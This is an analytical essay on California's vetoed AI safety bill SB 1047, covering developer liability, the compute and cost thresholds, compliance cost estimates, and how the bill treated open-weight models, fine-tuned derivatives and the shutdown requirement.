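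Without a statute, a company can reduce its exposure to liability by not investigating its risks too closely. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, because their findings can later help a plaintiff. SB 1047 would have made the investigation compulsory. Apart from any penalties under the bill, companies would have lost the option of staying ignorant, and the investigations would have created records that some would have preferred not to have.

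A private plaintiff might also have used a breach of SB 1047 to prove negligence. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant broke a law, the breach caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of injury. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to comply with the law would have done. SB 1047 gave private plaintiffs no right to sue under it, but it did not bar them from using a breach this way in an ordinary negligence case.

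How much the presumption would have helped a plaintiff depends on which duty the developer broke. It would have been useless for the duty to take reasonable care, because the plaintiff would have to prove carelessness to show the breach. A plaintiff could easily prove that an audit was missing, but would struggle to show that this caused a hacker to attack a hospital. The presumption would have been most valuable when a developer ignored a specific safeguard in its own protocol and that caused the harm. Even then, someone hurt in a small incident might have been unable to use it, because the legislature wrote these duties to prevent critical harms.

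### Harms larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer with $2 billion in assets causes $5 billion of harm, the victims will go without at least $3 billion, whatever the court awards. The RAND primer notes that this limit may leave a developer with too little reason to be careful. It also limits what SB 1047 could have added, because once private lawsuits have bankrupted a developer, a claim by the attorney general only adds another claimant for the same money.

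Weil thinks much of the expected harm from AI lies in events so severe that no lawsuit could compensate for them. He favours strict liability for frontier AI developers, which would make them pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability. Weil also wants courts to use punitive damages to make developers pay for risks of harm too large to compensate. SB 1047 kept the ordinary negligence standard and the existing limits on punitive damages.

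Ramakrishnan opposes general strict liability for AI. He argues that developers capture only part of the benefit their models bring to society, so making them pay for all the harm would lead them to hold back useful abilities. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Under strict liability, the developer would owe the victim even though it did nothing wrong by teaching well. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the beneficial kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's reason to refuse any particular request that might end in a lawsuit.

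A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would adopt it, since they have generally refused to impose strict liability on sellers of dangerous items such as guns. He also sees no clear line between a model that can attack a power grid and one that can find flaws in complicated code.

He also argues that negligence probably gives companies too small to pay for a disaster better incentives than strict liability does. In a hypothetical case, a company with $2 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 billion in harm, and a $15 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $25 million of expected harm, so it is worth its cost to society. Under strict liability, the company loses its $2 billion if the harm occurs, however careful it was. Halving the chance saves it only $10 million in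 expected losses, so it skips the precaution. Under negligence, it owes nothing if it takes reasonable care, but skipping the precaution exposes it to an expected loss of $20 million, so it spends the $15 million.

This works only if courts can tell careful companies from careless ones. It also fails for more expensive precautions. If the precaution cost $22 million, it would still be worthwhile to society, but the company would skip it under either rule. That is one argument for requiring safety measures directly instead of waiting for lawsuits, and the RAND primer suggests minimum safety requirements as a remedy.

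### The expected cost of a $5 billion harm

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a developer's carelessness contributes to a $5 billion harm. If the developer always had to pay in full, its expected cost would be $5 million a year. But it might win in court, and its chance of winning depends on how strong existing law is. The table compares two assumptions about that strength. The percentages are invented, and both cases assume the developer can afford to pay.

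| Assumption about existing law | Chance of having to pay without the bill | Chance with the bill | Expected yearly cost without the bill | Expected yearly cost with the bill | Added by the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: courts usually find a duty | 80% | 85% | $4 million | $4.25 million | $250,000 |
| Weak: courts usually find no duty | 20% | 60% | $1 million | $3 million | $2 million |

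The bill adds eight times as much liability if existing law is weak as it does if existing law is strong, because the attorney general could then win cases that private plaintiffs would lose. If existing law is strong, most victims would win anyway, and the bill mainly makes carelessness easier to prove. Wiener's description of existing law matches the top row, and Andreessen Horowitz's matches the bottom row. Each side's view of the law therefore fits its conclusion about the bill, and they disagree because they predict different rulings from judges.

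The result also depends on the other assumptions. If the developer has only $2 billion, the added cost falls to $100,000 in the top row and $800,000 in the bottom one. If the developer has the original amount but the yearly chance of the harm is 1 in 100, the added cost rises to $2.5 million and $20 million. The bottom row also assumes that a court would have let the attorney general recover the victims' losses and not only the state's own. The maximum penalty for a first violation adds little, at most $50,000 a year for a model with $500 million in computing costs.

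### Lawsuits and insurance since the veto

Developers have faced large claims without SB 1047. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors over pirated copies of their books. That is three times the damage at which the bill would have treated a cyberattack as a critical harm, and five times the maximum penalty for a later violation involving a $1 billion model. The claim arose under federal copyright law, so the bill would not have affected it. But the settlement shows that a leading developer could agree to pay that much and stay in business, which makes the $5 billion example more plausible than it might have seemed in 2024.

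The lawsuits over chatbots are closer to the subject of the bill, because they concern models' effects on people. Ramakrishnan lists several. In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. Seven more complaints against OpenAI followed on a single day in November. In December, another complaint alleged that the company's chatbot had fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother. Several of the complaints allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release a model sooner. SB 1047's record-keeping rules would have made evidence of this kind easier to find.

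In 2025, a trial court in Florida refused to dismiss claims against the chatbot company Character.AI. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones. A settlement creates no precedent, so the law on duty of care remains about as uncertain as before. But the cases support Wiener's claim that injured people could already take developers to court. SB 1047 would not have treated any of the deaths in these cases as a critical harm.

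Insurance could in principle turn a rare, ruinous loss into a regular expense, but it works badly for AI. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few for AI. A flaw in one widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once. Misuse is especially hard to price because a general-purpose model can be misused in so many ways. SB 1047 did not require developers to carry insurance. Its audits and published protocols might have helped insurers tell careful developers from careless ones, though any extra liability would have raised premiums.

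In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims, since insurers were reluctant to provide enough cover. The next month it reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from business policies. Some of the money a venture fund invested for chips and researchers might then go to claimants. Companies could have paid damages under SB 1047 from the same money, and would have had to pay punitive damages themselves in any case, because California does not allow insurers to cover them.

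## Compute and cost records: which developers were covered and what compliance would cost

SB 1047 would have imposed developer obligations on a company only if it trained a covered model. For a model trained from scratch to be covered, its training had to use more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. A run efficient enough to exceed 10^26 operations for less than $100 million would not have produced a covered model, nor would an inefficient run that cost more but used fewer operations.

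### What 10^26 operations cost

Cloud companies rent AI chips by the hour. The Nvidia H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a large run might reach 40 percent of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. A company with 25,000 H100s would need nearly four months.

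A run of exactly 10^26 operations would have passed the $100 million cost test only if an H100 rented for more than $1.44 an hour ($100 million divided by 69 million hours). This figure is fairly firm, falling to $1.08 if the chips achieved 30 percent of their top speed and rising to $1.80 at 50 percent.

H100s rented for more than that in October 2026. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The run would cost $190 million at the first price and $245 million at the second. Even at $1.49, the cheapest offer in IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated that month), it would cost $103 million, just over the bill's $100 million threshold.

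The result changes if the developer uses 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but runs twice as fast on an H100. It is probably the usual choice for the largest models now, according to a discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* on the forum LessWrong. The run then needs 35 million chip-hours, and the price at which it reaches $100 million doubles to $2.88 per chip-hour. That is between the two October prices, so the run would cost $95 million at one and $123 million at the other.

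The table repeats the calculation for Nvidia's newer B200, which is a little more than twice as fast as the H100. The B200 price is the late November figure in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). All four rows assume that the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed.

| Chip and arithmetic | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Hourly price at which the run costs $100 million | Hourly price in late 2026 | Cost of the run |
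|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 69 million | $1.44 | $2.74 | $190 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 million | $2.88 | $2.74 | $95 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | $3.24 | $9.52 | $294 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 15 million | $6.48 | $9.52 | $147 million |

The B200 rows are less certain because price trackers disagree about new chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median posted price for the newest generation at $5.45 in November 2026, which would bring the cost of the 8-bit run down to $84 million. But that group includes a cheaper graphics card, which probably lowers the median.

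Sarı's median rent for the newest generation of chips was only $2.12 in October 2024. By spring 2026, chips were so scarce that the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *The Great GPU Shortage*, compared renting a cluster to buying drugs.

The bill required the developer to make a reasonable assessment of the "average market prices of cloud compute" at the start of training. It did not specify the type of chip or the length of the rental contract, and SemiAnalysis tracks contracts from a month to five years long. A developer whose run cost about $100 million would have had some freedom to choose a price that kept it outside the bill, though the choice would not have mattered for a run several times larger.

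### What the agency could and could not change

From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have changed the 10^26 compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold. Andreessen Horowitz objected in its August 2024 letter that regulators would have "far too much unchecked discretion" and might use it to extend the bill to startups.

The $100 million cost floor would have considerably limited the agency's discretion to lower the compute threshold. At $2.74 an hour, $100 million buys about 5.3 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. If the agency had cut the threshold to 10^25, a startup's model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would have met the new threshold but still not been covered, because the run would have cost $76 million. In 8-bit arithmetic, $100 million buys slightly more than 10^26 operations, so lowering the threshold from 10^26 would have covered no additional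 developers.

The agency could have exempted as many models as it liked by raising the threshold. If it had set the threshold at 10^27 operations, a developer could have spent several hundred million dollars on a training run without having any obligations under the bill.

### Which models passed the tests

Few developers publish how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. The research institute Epoch AI lists models that it thinks used at least 10^25 operations. It estimates compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the training run, if the developer has disclosed these figures. Otherwise it infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried the test-score method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

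No known model exceeded the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations when the legislature approved it in August 2024. Epoch's highest estimate for a model available then is 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google might have exceeded the threshold without outsiders knowing, since Epoch's estimate would only have to be too low by a factor of two. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still found no known model above the threshold early that year.

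Elon Musk's xAI then released Grok-3 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and classes this as one of its more precise estimates. Epoch treats the most confident figures in its main database, *AI Models*, as accurate within a factor of three, and even a third of the Grok-3 estimate is above the threshold. The run also comfortably passed the cost test, since in 16-bit arithmetic it would have cost $460 million at only $1.44 an hour. If Newsom had signed the bill, xAI would probably have been the first company with a covered model on the market.

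The table shows where the main developers stood in mid-2025, using the largest model for which Epoch gave a number.

| Developer | Kind of company | Model | Estimated operations | Share of the threshold | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Well-funded laboratory | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% | High precision |
| Anthropic | Well-funded laboratory | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150% | Speculative |
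| OpenAI | Well-funded laboratory | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% | Low precision |
| Meta | Large company | Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training | 5.2 × 10^25 | 52% | High precision, but preliminary |
| Google | Large company | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% | Low precision |
| Mistral | Well-funded startup | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | Low precision |
| Inflection | Well-funded startup | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10% | High precision |

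Anthropic's place in the table is doubtful. Epoch estimated that Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the threshold. Google and OpenAI may have ranked higher than the table suggests, because Epoch had no estimate for newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The estimates also change. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast from a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts two models above 10^26 in April 2025. Claude Opus 4 did not come out until May, so the second model must have been one that Epoch later put below the threshold.

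GPT-4.5 shows why it mattered that the bill required a model to meet both the cost and compute thresholds. Trained in 16-bit arithmetic, it would have cost more than $100 million at any price above $2.25 an hour, but by Epoch's estimate it used well under 10^26 operations. Its successor, GPT-5, may also have fallen short, since Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that it used less computing than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. But the bill seems to count computing from every stage, and OpenAI may have used a lot of it in the later ones, so nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-5 would have been covered.

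By 2026 the leading laboratories had far exceeded the bill's compute and cost thresholds. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known run, but undisclosed runs may be larger. The LessWrong discussion puts the largest 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI at about 10^27. It multiplies the speed of 200,000 H100s by three months at 40 percent use, which gives 1.3 × 10^27. A second LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives the same figure, perhaps from the same arithmetic, so it adds little independent support. In 8-bit arithmetic on H100s, a run of 10^27 operations would cost about $950 million at $2.74 an hour. Even if the compute estimate were five times too high, the models would still exceed both thresholds.

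Only a projection is available for the total number of models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. For 2027, its cautious scenario gave 10 and its aggressive scenario gave 80. The projection does not apply the $100 million test, and it counts each large training run once even if the developer later released several versions of the model.

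The number of companies is much smaller than the number of models, because each company trains several. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the largest developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The estimates above put three of them over the threshold, and the other two surely have enough chips to cross it. A few more companies, including Chinese ones, may belong on the list. On this evidence, the bill would have covered no known developer in August 2024, one or two in mid-2025 and perhaps five to ten now. The first two counts rest on published estimates for specific models, but the last is a guess.

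### Whether startups would have been covered

Wiener had told investors that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that this threshold was "largely meaningless" because training costs at even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" it. As evidence, the firm wrote that many startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

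A startup's funding covers more than the training of one model. Suppose a startup raises $150 million and spends $100 million of it on computing. Some of that pays for experiments and some for running the product for customers, and the rest may be split between two or three models, so no single training run would cost close to $100 million. The firm also counted the cost of data, which the bill left out.

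Anthropic had raised billions of dollars by 2024, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, cost "a few $10M's to train", as Epoch AI notes. If one of the best-funded laboratories in the world could train its leading model for well under $100 million, early-stage startups were not routinely spending more. Mistral Large 2, which came out the month before Andreessen Horowitz sent its letter, would cost about $40 million to train at $2.74 an hour. A startup that spent all of its $10 million on one run could buy about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold.

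The claim was therefore wrong about 2024, but the worry behind it had some basis. xAI was founded in 2023 and trained a model far above both thresholds within two years. A very young company could become a covered developer if it raised enough money, possibly before it had much revenue. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a covered developer with no sales would have had the same duties as Google. The legislature addressed this by including a revenue test in Wiener's SB 53. In response to opponents, it later raised the revenue that made a company a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly analysis of September 2025.

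Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that the number of covered models would "likely at least triple within the year", but no models were covered at the time. It had counted three models that it believed had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4. That was the threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The developers had trained these three from scratch, so the threshold for them was 10^26 operations, which none of them reached.

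Andreessen Horowitz had the wrong starting point, but its forecast of the growth rate was about right. Epoch AI estimates that four models available at the start of August 2024 had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. By mid-2025 eleven had, not counting the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth or models for which Epoch gave no number. At the bill's actual threshold, Epoch's projection for 2026 is also a tripling in one year, from about 10 models to about 30.

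The firm's conclusion that the bill would soon cover "a large number of startups" was less well supported. It cited Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, and compared SB 1047 to American export controls from the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. Those controls measured only computing speed. SB 1047 also required a developer to spend $100 million, and as computing gets cheaper, a developer needs more operations to reach that amount. If the price of computing fell by nine tenths, a run that now costs $190 million would cost $19 million, and the startup that paid for it would have no duties under the bill. The bill would have covered startups only if they spent much more money on a single model.

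The comparison was stronger when applied to fine-tuning, because the draft the firm was reading set no minimum cost for fine-tuning a covered model. Cheaper computing could eventually have turned a modest project into a covered one. That would have taken a while, since 3 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic still cost about $57 million at $2.74 an hour. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum two weeks after the letter.

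The weakness of a fixed threshold is that it covers more models over time. Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030 if the trend continues, and warns that regulators would have to either cope with that many or keep raising the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers instead a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, which would cover a steady 14 to 16 models in its median forecast. SB 1047 left later thresholds to the agency, which had to issue new figures every year from 2027 but had no duty to keep the number of models small.

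### What a covered developer would have spent

Supporters of compute thresholds expect the burden to be light mainly because few companies would be covered. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out training runs on this scale, and only once or twice a year. That keeps the total cost to the industry low but gives little indication of what each company would pay.

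The people who argued over SB 1047 mostly described the cost of compliance without giving dollar figures. Andreessen Horowitz called the duties "expensive and burdensome", especially for startups that would need outside lawyers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them "not onerous". Anthropic, which would have had to pay for compliance, told Newsom that the final version "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". Its opinion deserves the most weight because it already did much of the work the bill would have required, but it gave no dollar figure either.

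The bill's duties still allow a rough estimate of the cost of compliance. The numbers below assume that an employee costs $400,000 a year, including overheads. The staff numbers and fees are also assumptions, and they are mainly useful for showing which duties matter most.

| Duty | Assumed resources | First-year cost | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol, and yearly statement | 2 to 5 staff | $0.8 million to $2 million | Moderate, because several companies already write such plans |
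| Testing before release | 5 to 20 staff, with $0.5 million to $2 million for computing and outside experts | $2.5 million to $10 million | Weak, because the bill set no list of tests |
| Outside audit | One contract | $0.5 million to $2 million | Very weak, because few firms offered such audits |
| Incident reports and whistleblower channel | 1 to 3 staff | $0.4 million to $1.2 million | Moderate, if incidents are rare |
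| Total | | $4.2 million to $15.2 million | Order of magnitude only |

For a run that cost $100 million, complying would cost about 4 to 15 percent as much as the computing. Most of the work depends on the range of dangers a developer tests for and hardly at all on the size of the run, so the share falls as runs get larger. It is 0.5 to 1.7 percent for a run of $875 million, roughly what Grok-3 would cost at $2.74 an hour. Andreessen Horowitz was right that fixed costs favour big companies, but even the smallest company affected could have spent $100 million on a single model. Costs would fall after the first year because the largest round of testing comes before release, but the developer would still have had to review its safeguards and hire an auditor every year.

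Much of this spending was not new. In May 2024, three months before the legislature passed SB 1047, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish plans for managing severe risks. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include all five developers whose chips Epoch tracks and Magic, a coding startup, so a smaller company can evidently afford to write a plan. If a laboratory was already paying for three quarters of its protocol and testing, the bill would have added about $1.7 million to $6.2 million, or 2 to 6 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

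The remaining quarter of the cost would have gone on tasks that companies' voluntary commitments did not require. The bill would have required developers to keep detailed test records for as long as a model was in public use, plus five years. A senior officer would have had to describe in the signed statement how they had checked the company's compliance. The company would also have had to let employees report concerns anonymously, update those employees every month on its response, and send the reports to its directors every quarter. Each task would have taken staff time, but none would have been very expensive.

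The cost of the audit is the hardest to estimate. Audits would have begun in January 2026, but the state had until January 2027 to issue its rules for them, so the first auditors might have had to decide for themselves what an audit involved. Andreessen Horowitz complained that there were no standard measures of AI safety to audit against, and lawmakers later showed a similar concern. In July 2025, according to the California Assembly, they planned to delay the audits in SB 53 until 2030 to give a "nascent industry" time to grow. By September they had dropped the requirement. If the market for audits was too small in 2025, a few specialist firms could have charged high prices for the audits SB 1047 required from 2026.

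Incident reporting would have cost little unless something went wrong. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an event such as the theft of a model, counted from when they knew enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Anthropic thought this was too short. A company would have needed lawyers and engineers on call to meet the deadline, though large companies already keep such teams for ordinary data breaches.

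The table leaves out security, which might have cost more than everything in it. Developers would have had to protect their models appropriately against "advanced persistent threats" (in practice, skilled, well-funded hackers, often working for governments). This might have cost a company a few million dollars a year or many times more. The company would have had a strong reason to guard an asset worth over $100 million anyway, and nobody knows how much more the bill would have made it spend.

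The table also leaves out the cost of delay. If a model would bring in $50 million a month, waiting one extra month for test results would cost more than three times the highest total in the table. A developer could have avoided most of the delay by testing during training, and companies that already tested before release would have lost less time.

Even so, developers would probably have spent more on routine compliance than they could expect to pay in civil penalties. For a $100 million run, a developer would have needed a 42 percent chance each year of paying the maximum first penalty for the expected penalty to equal the lowest total in the table.

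### Customer checks by cluster operators

Companies that rent out computing power would have had separate duties only if they ran a cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. That would take about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 50,000 in 8-bit, so small cloud companies and university computing centres would have been exempt.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, contact details, payment source and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. It also had to log the customer's internet addresses, keep its records for seven years and be able to shut the customer's machines down promptly.

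A customer on this scale places an order worth more than $100 million, so the operator would already know who it was and how it was paying. The new work would mainly be the assessment, the record-keeping and the shutdown mechanism. If this work cost an operator $1 million a year and it had one such customer, whose run cost $190 million, the work would add about 0.5 percent to the price. The $1 million is a guess, but the true figure would have to be several times higher to make much difference to what a developer paid for computing. Anthropic had unsuccessfully asked the legislature to change the customer checks, but it still expected the burden to be manageable if the state applied the rules sensibly.

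## Open-weight models as a case study: liability for copies others run

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how customers use it, fix a weak safeguard quickly and switch the model off in an emergency. If the company publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can run a copy on their own machines, and the company has no control over that copy. The company can release a safer version, but users can keep running the old one.

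SB 1047 held open-weight and closed developers to the same standard. Under the text the Legislature sent to Newsom, a developer had to take reasonable care, before release, to put in safeguards that would keep a covered model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Some duties, such as protecting the model from hackers, applied only to copies the developer controlled. The duty of care had no such limit, so an open-weight developer had to do nearly all of its prevention before the first download.

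Open release also makes damages a larger financial risk to the developer than a court order to withdraw the model. Such an order could cost a closed developer months of revenue. Meta gave its Llama models away, so an order would have cost it little in sales and left every downloaded copy running. But Meta could have owed damages for what strangers did with those copies. A developer that earns nothing directly from a model has little income to offset that risk, and the cheapest way to avoid it is to keep the weights private.

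### Who answered for which copy

Suppose a company trains a model well above both thresholds and publishes its weights, and four users download it.

Suppose four users download a company's open-weight covered model. The first runs it unchanged. An unmodified copy was a covered model derivative under the bill, so the company's duty of care extended to it and the user had no duties. The second spends $10,000 on fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals to help with attacks. This user is not a developer either, because the fine-tuning is far below both thresholds, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The third, a business, spends $20 million on fine-tuning, which buys about 10^25 operations at $2.74 an hour for an H100. It is still not a developer, because a fine-tuner had to pass both thresholds. The fourth spends $60 million and just passes 3 × 10^25 operations, so it has made a new covered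 model and becomes that model's developer.

| What the user does | Enrolled text, read literally | Sponsors' summary | Developer under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model unchanged | Derivative | Derivative | Original company |
| Strips its safeguards for $10,000 | Neither a covered model nor a derivative | Derivative | Original company |
| Fine-tunes it for $20 million | Derivative | Derivative | Original company |
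| Fine-tunes it for $60 million | New covered model | New covered model | The fine-tuner |

Read literally, the enrolled text made the original company responsible for a copy that another business spent $20 million fine-tuning, but not for the copy without safeguards, the one most likely to help a terrorist. This is so odd that it was probably a drafting mistake. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the July definition of a derivative as covering copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, and mentioned no minimum cost. In August the drafters apparently took the $10 million condition from the definition of a covered model, where it protected small fine-tuners, and copied it into the definition of a derivative, where it had a very different effect.

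The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* omits the cost condition and defines a derivative as any "copy of or modified version of a covered model". The *Guide to SB 1047* likewise treats a fine-tuned copy as a derivative until the fine-tuning reaches 3 × 10^25 operations. A court could have reached the same result by reading "the cost of which" as a description of the 3 × 10^25 ceiling rather than a separate test for each copy. That reading strains the grammar, but judges sometimes accept such readings when the more natural one would be absurd.

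An open-weight developer could have taken little reassurance from the literal reading. The developer's protocol had to explain how its tests dealt with post-training modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever they cost. A cheaply fine-tuned copy might also have become a derivative again once somebody built it into an application, because the definition of a derivative included copies combined with other software and set no minimum cost for them. The attorney general could also have argued that the original release "materially enabled" whatever a copy did after its safeguards were removed.

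In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against every fine-tune below the threshold. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI had said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. The training figure is 65 million times as large. If cost were proportional to tokens, that much fine-tuning would cost less than $2 for a model with $100 million in computing costs. Removing safeguards may cost much more than that and still be very cheap.

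The committee was discussing a draft that required "reasonable assurance". Under the August standard of reasonable care, a developer could have stripped the refusals from its own model before release and tested what it could do. If the stripped model gave little help with a weapon or a cyberattack, the developer would have had a good case for publishing the weights. The sponsors' page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* says roughly that a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it and making a reasonable determination. But if the stripped model gave substantial help, the developer would have had no safeguard that could survive release, and the duty of care could have amounted to a ban on publishing.

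### The shutdown duty

The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model, which opponents called a kill switch. Whether an open-weight developer could comply depended on whose copies the shutdown had to cover, and the legislature changed this scope several times.

Before June, the bill's wording covered all copies and derivatives on machines in the possession of "a person", which could mean anyone. An open-weight developer could have complied only by building a remote off-switch into the model, which a competent user could have removed. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, was therefore justified in joining a coalition letter in May that complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models.

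The California Legislature's 5 June draft narrowed the duty to machines held by developers and cluster operators. CalChamber found the licence exemption confusing. It covered copies whose licence the developer neither negotiated separately nor granted at its discretion, and the standard licence of an open-weight model seems to fit that description.

Later that month the Assembly committee rewrote the definition to cover the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and derivatives that the developer controlled. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory lists the same three items, with the condition about control attached only to derivatives. Wiener had told Andreessen Horowitz that the duty applied only to models the developer controlled, but the firm told him in August that it therefore applied to every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not".

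The July text supported both readings. A downloaded copy counted as a derivative because it was an unmodified copy, and it was exempt from shutdown because the developer did not control it. But the model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the copy also met the definition of a covered model. The August amendments resolved this by limiting the second item to a covered model "controlled by a developer". According to the sponsors' summary, this meant a developer had no duty to shut down released copies that other people were using.

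Andreessen Horowitz also objected that developers had to have the kill switch ready before training, when they could not yet know whether the bill would cover the model. In practice a developer sets its computing budget in advance, so only one planning a run close to the thresholds would have been in doubt. The firm warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, as they exploit backdoors in encryption. That is a serious objection to code inside a model, but the committee had explained that developers could build the shutdown into the hardware that trained or ran it. A company with its own data centre would need to be able to cut off its own servers, which costs little.

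Opponents kept objecting to kill switches after the bill's text had changed. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), dated 6 September, still listed kill switches and full shutdown among the bill's faults. For copies run by other people, that objection had been accurate in May and arguable in July, but it was wrong by September. The bill still required developers to have a way to shut down models they ran themselves. It also required cluster operators to have one for their very largest customers, which would not have included a startup running a downloaded model on a few rented machines.

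### The open-weight objections and the replies

Meta had more reason than most companies to worry about derivatives. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June 2024 that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He added that nobody had yet developed benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required. CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports that Meta also argued developers would publish less if they feared being held responsible for every use of their code.

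Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't cover startups" and "doesn't ban open sourcing". Both statements were true for most of the industry, but Meta's argument was that the bill would deter companies from publishing weights, which can happen without a ban. Meta had recently withheld an advanced model from Europe. Andreessen Horowitz blamed European regulation, and Representative Zoe Lofgren cited the case in a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). The decision shows that Meta was willing to hold a model back from a large market, but European law is different enough that this is weak evidence of how likely SB 1047 was to have the same effect.

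Meta overstated the liability. A developer would not have been liable for every use of its model, because the duty of care concerned critical harms and a careful developer would not have breached it. According to the sponsors' summary, judges would also often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. This would have helped a developer whose model was no more useful to criminals than others already available. The bill's separate exclusion for public information would have helped developers less, because information available only from another covered model did not count as public.

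The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, objected in an open letter in June that the bill gave companies some responsibility for whatever people made from their models, even though companies have almost no control over a model after someone downloads it (Bloomberg Law, *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, 2024). Wiener promised that open-source developers would not be liable for heavily fine-tuned versions and would not need a shutdown switch for released models.

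He kept both promises. The 5 June draft ended the original developer's responsibility once someone fine-tuned a model with more than 25 percent of the computing used to train it. Later drafts replaced that threshold with 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 3 percent of the original computing for a model trained with 10^27. But the people most likely to strip safeguards would use far less computing than either threshold, so the changes did not relieve developers of responsibility for the copies that worried them most. When the bill reached Newsom, the AI Alliance said its concerns remained.

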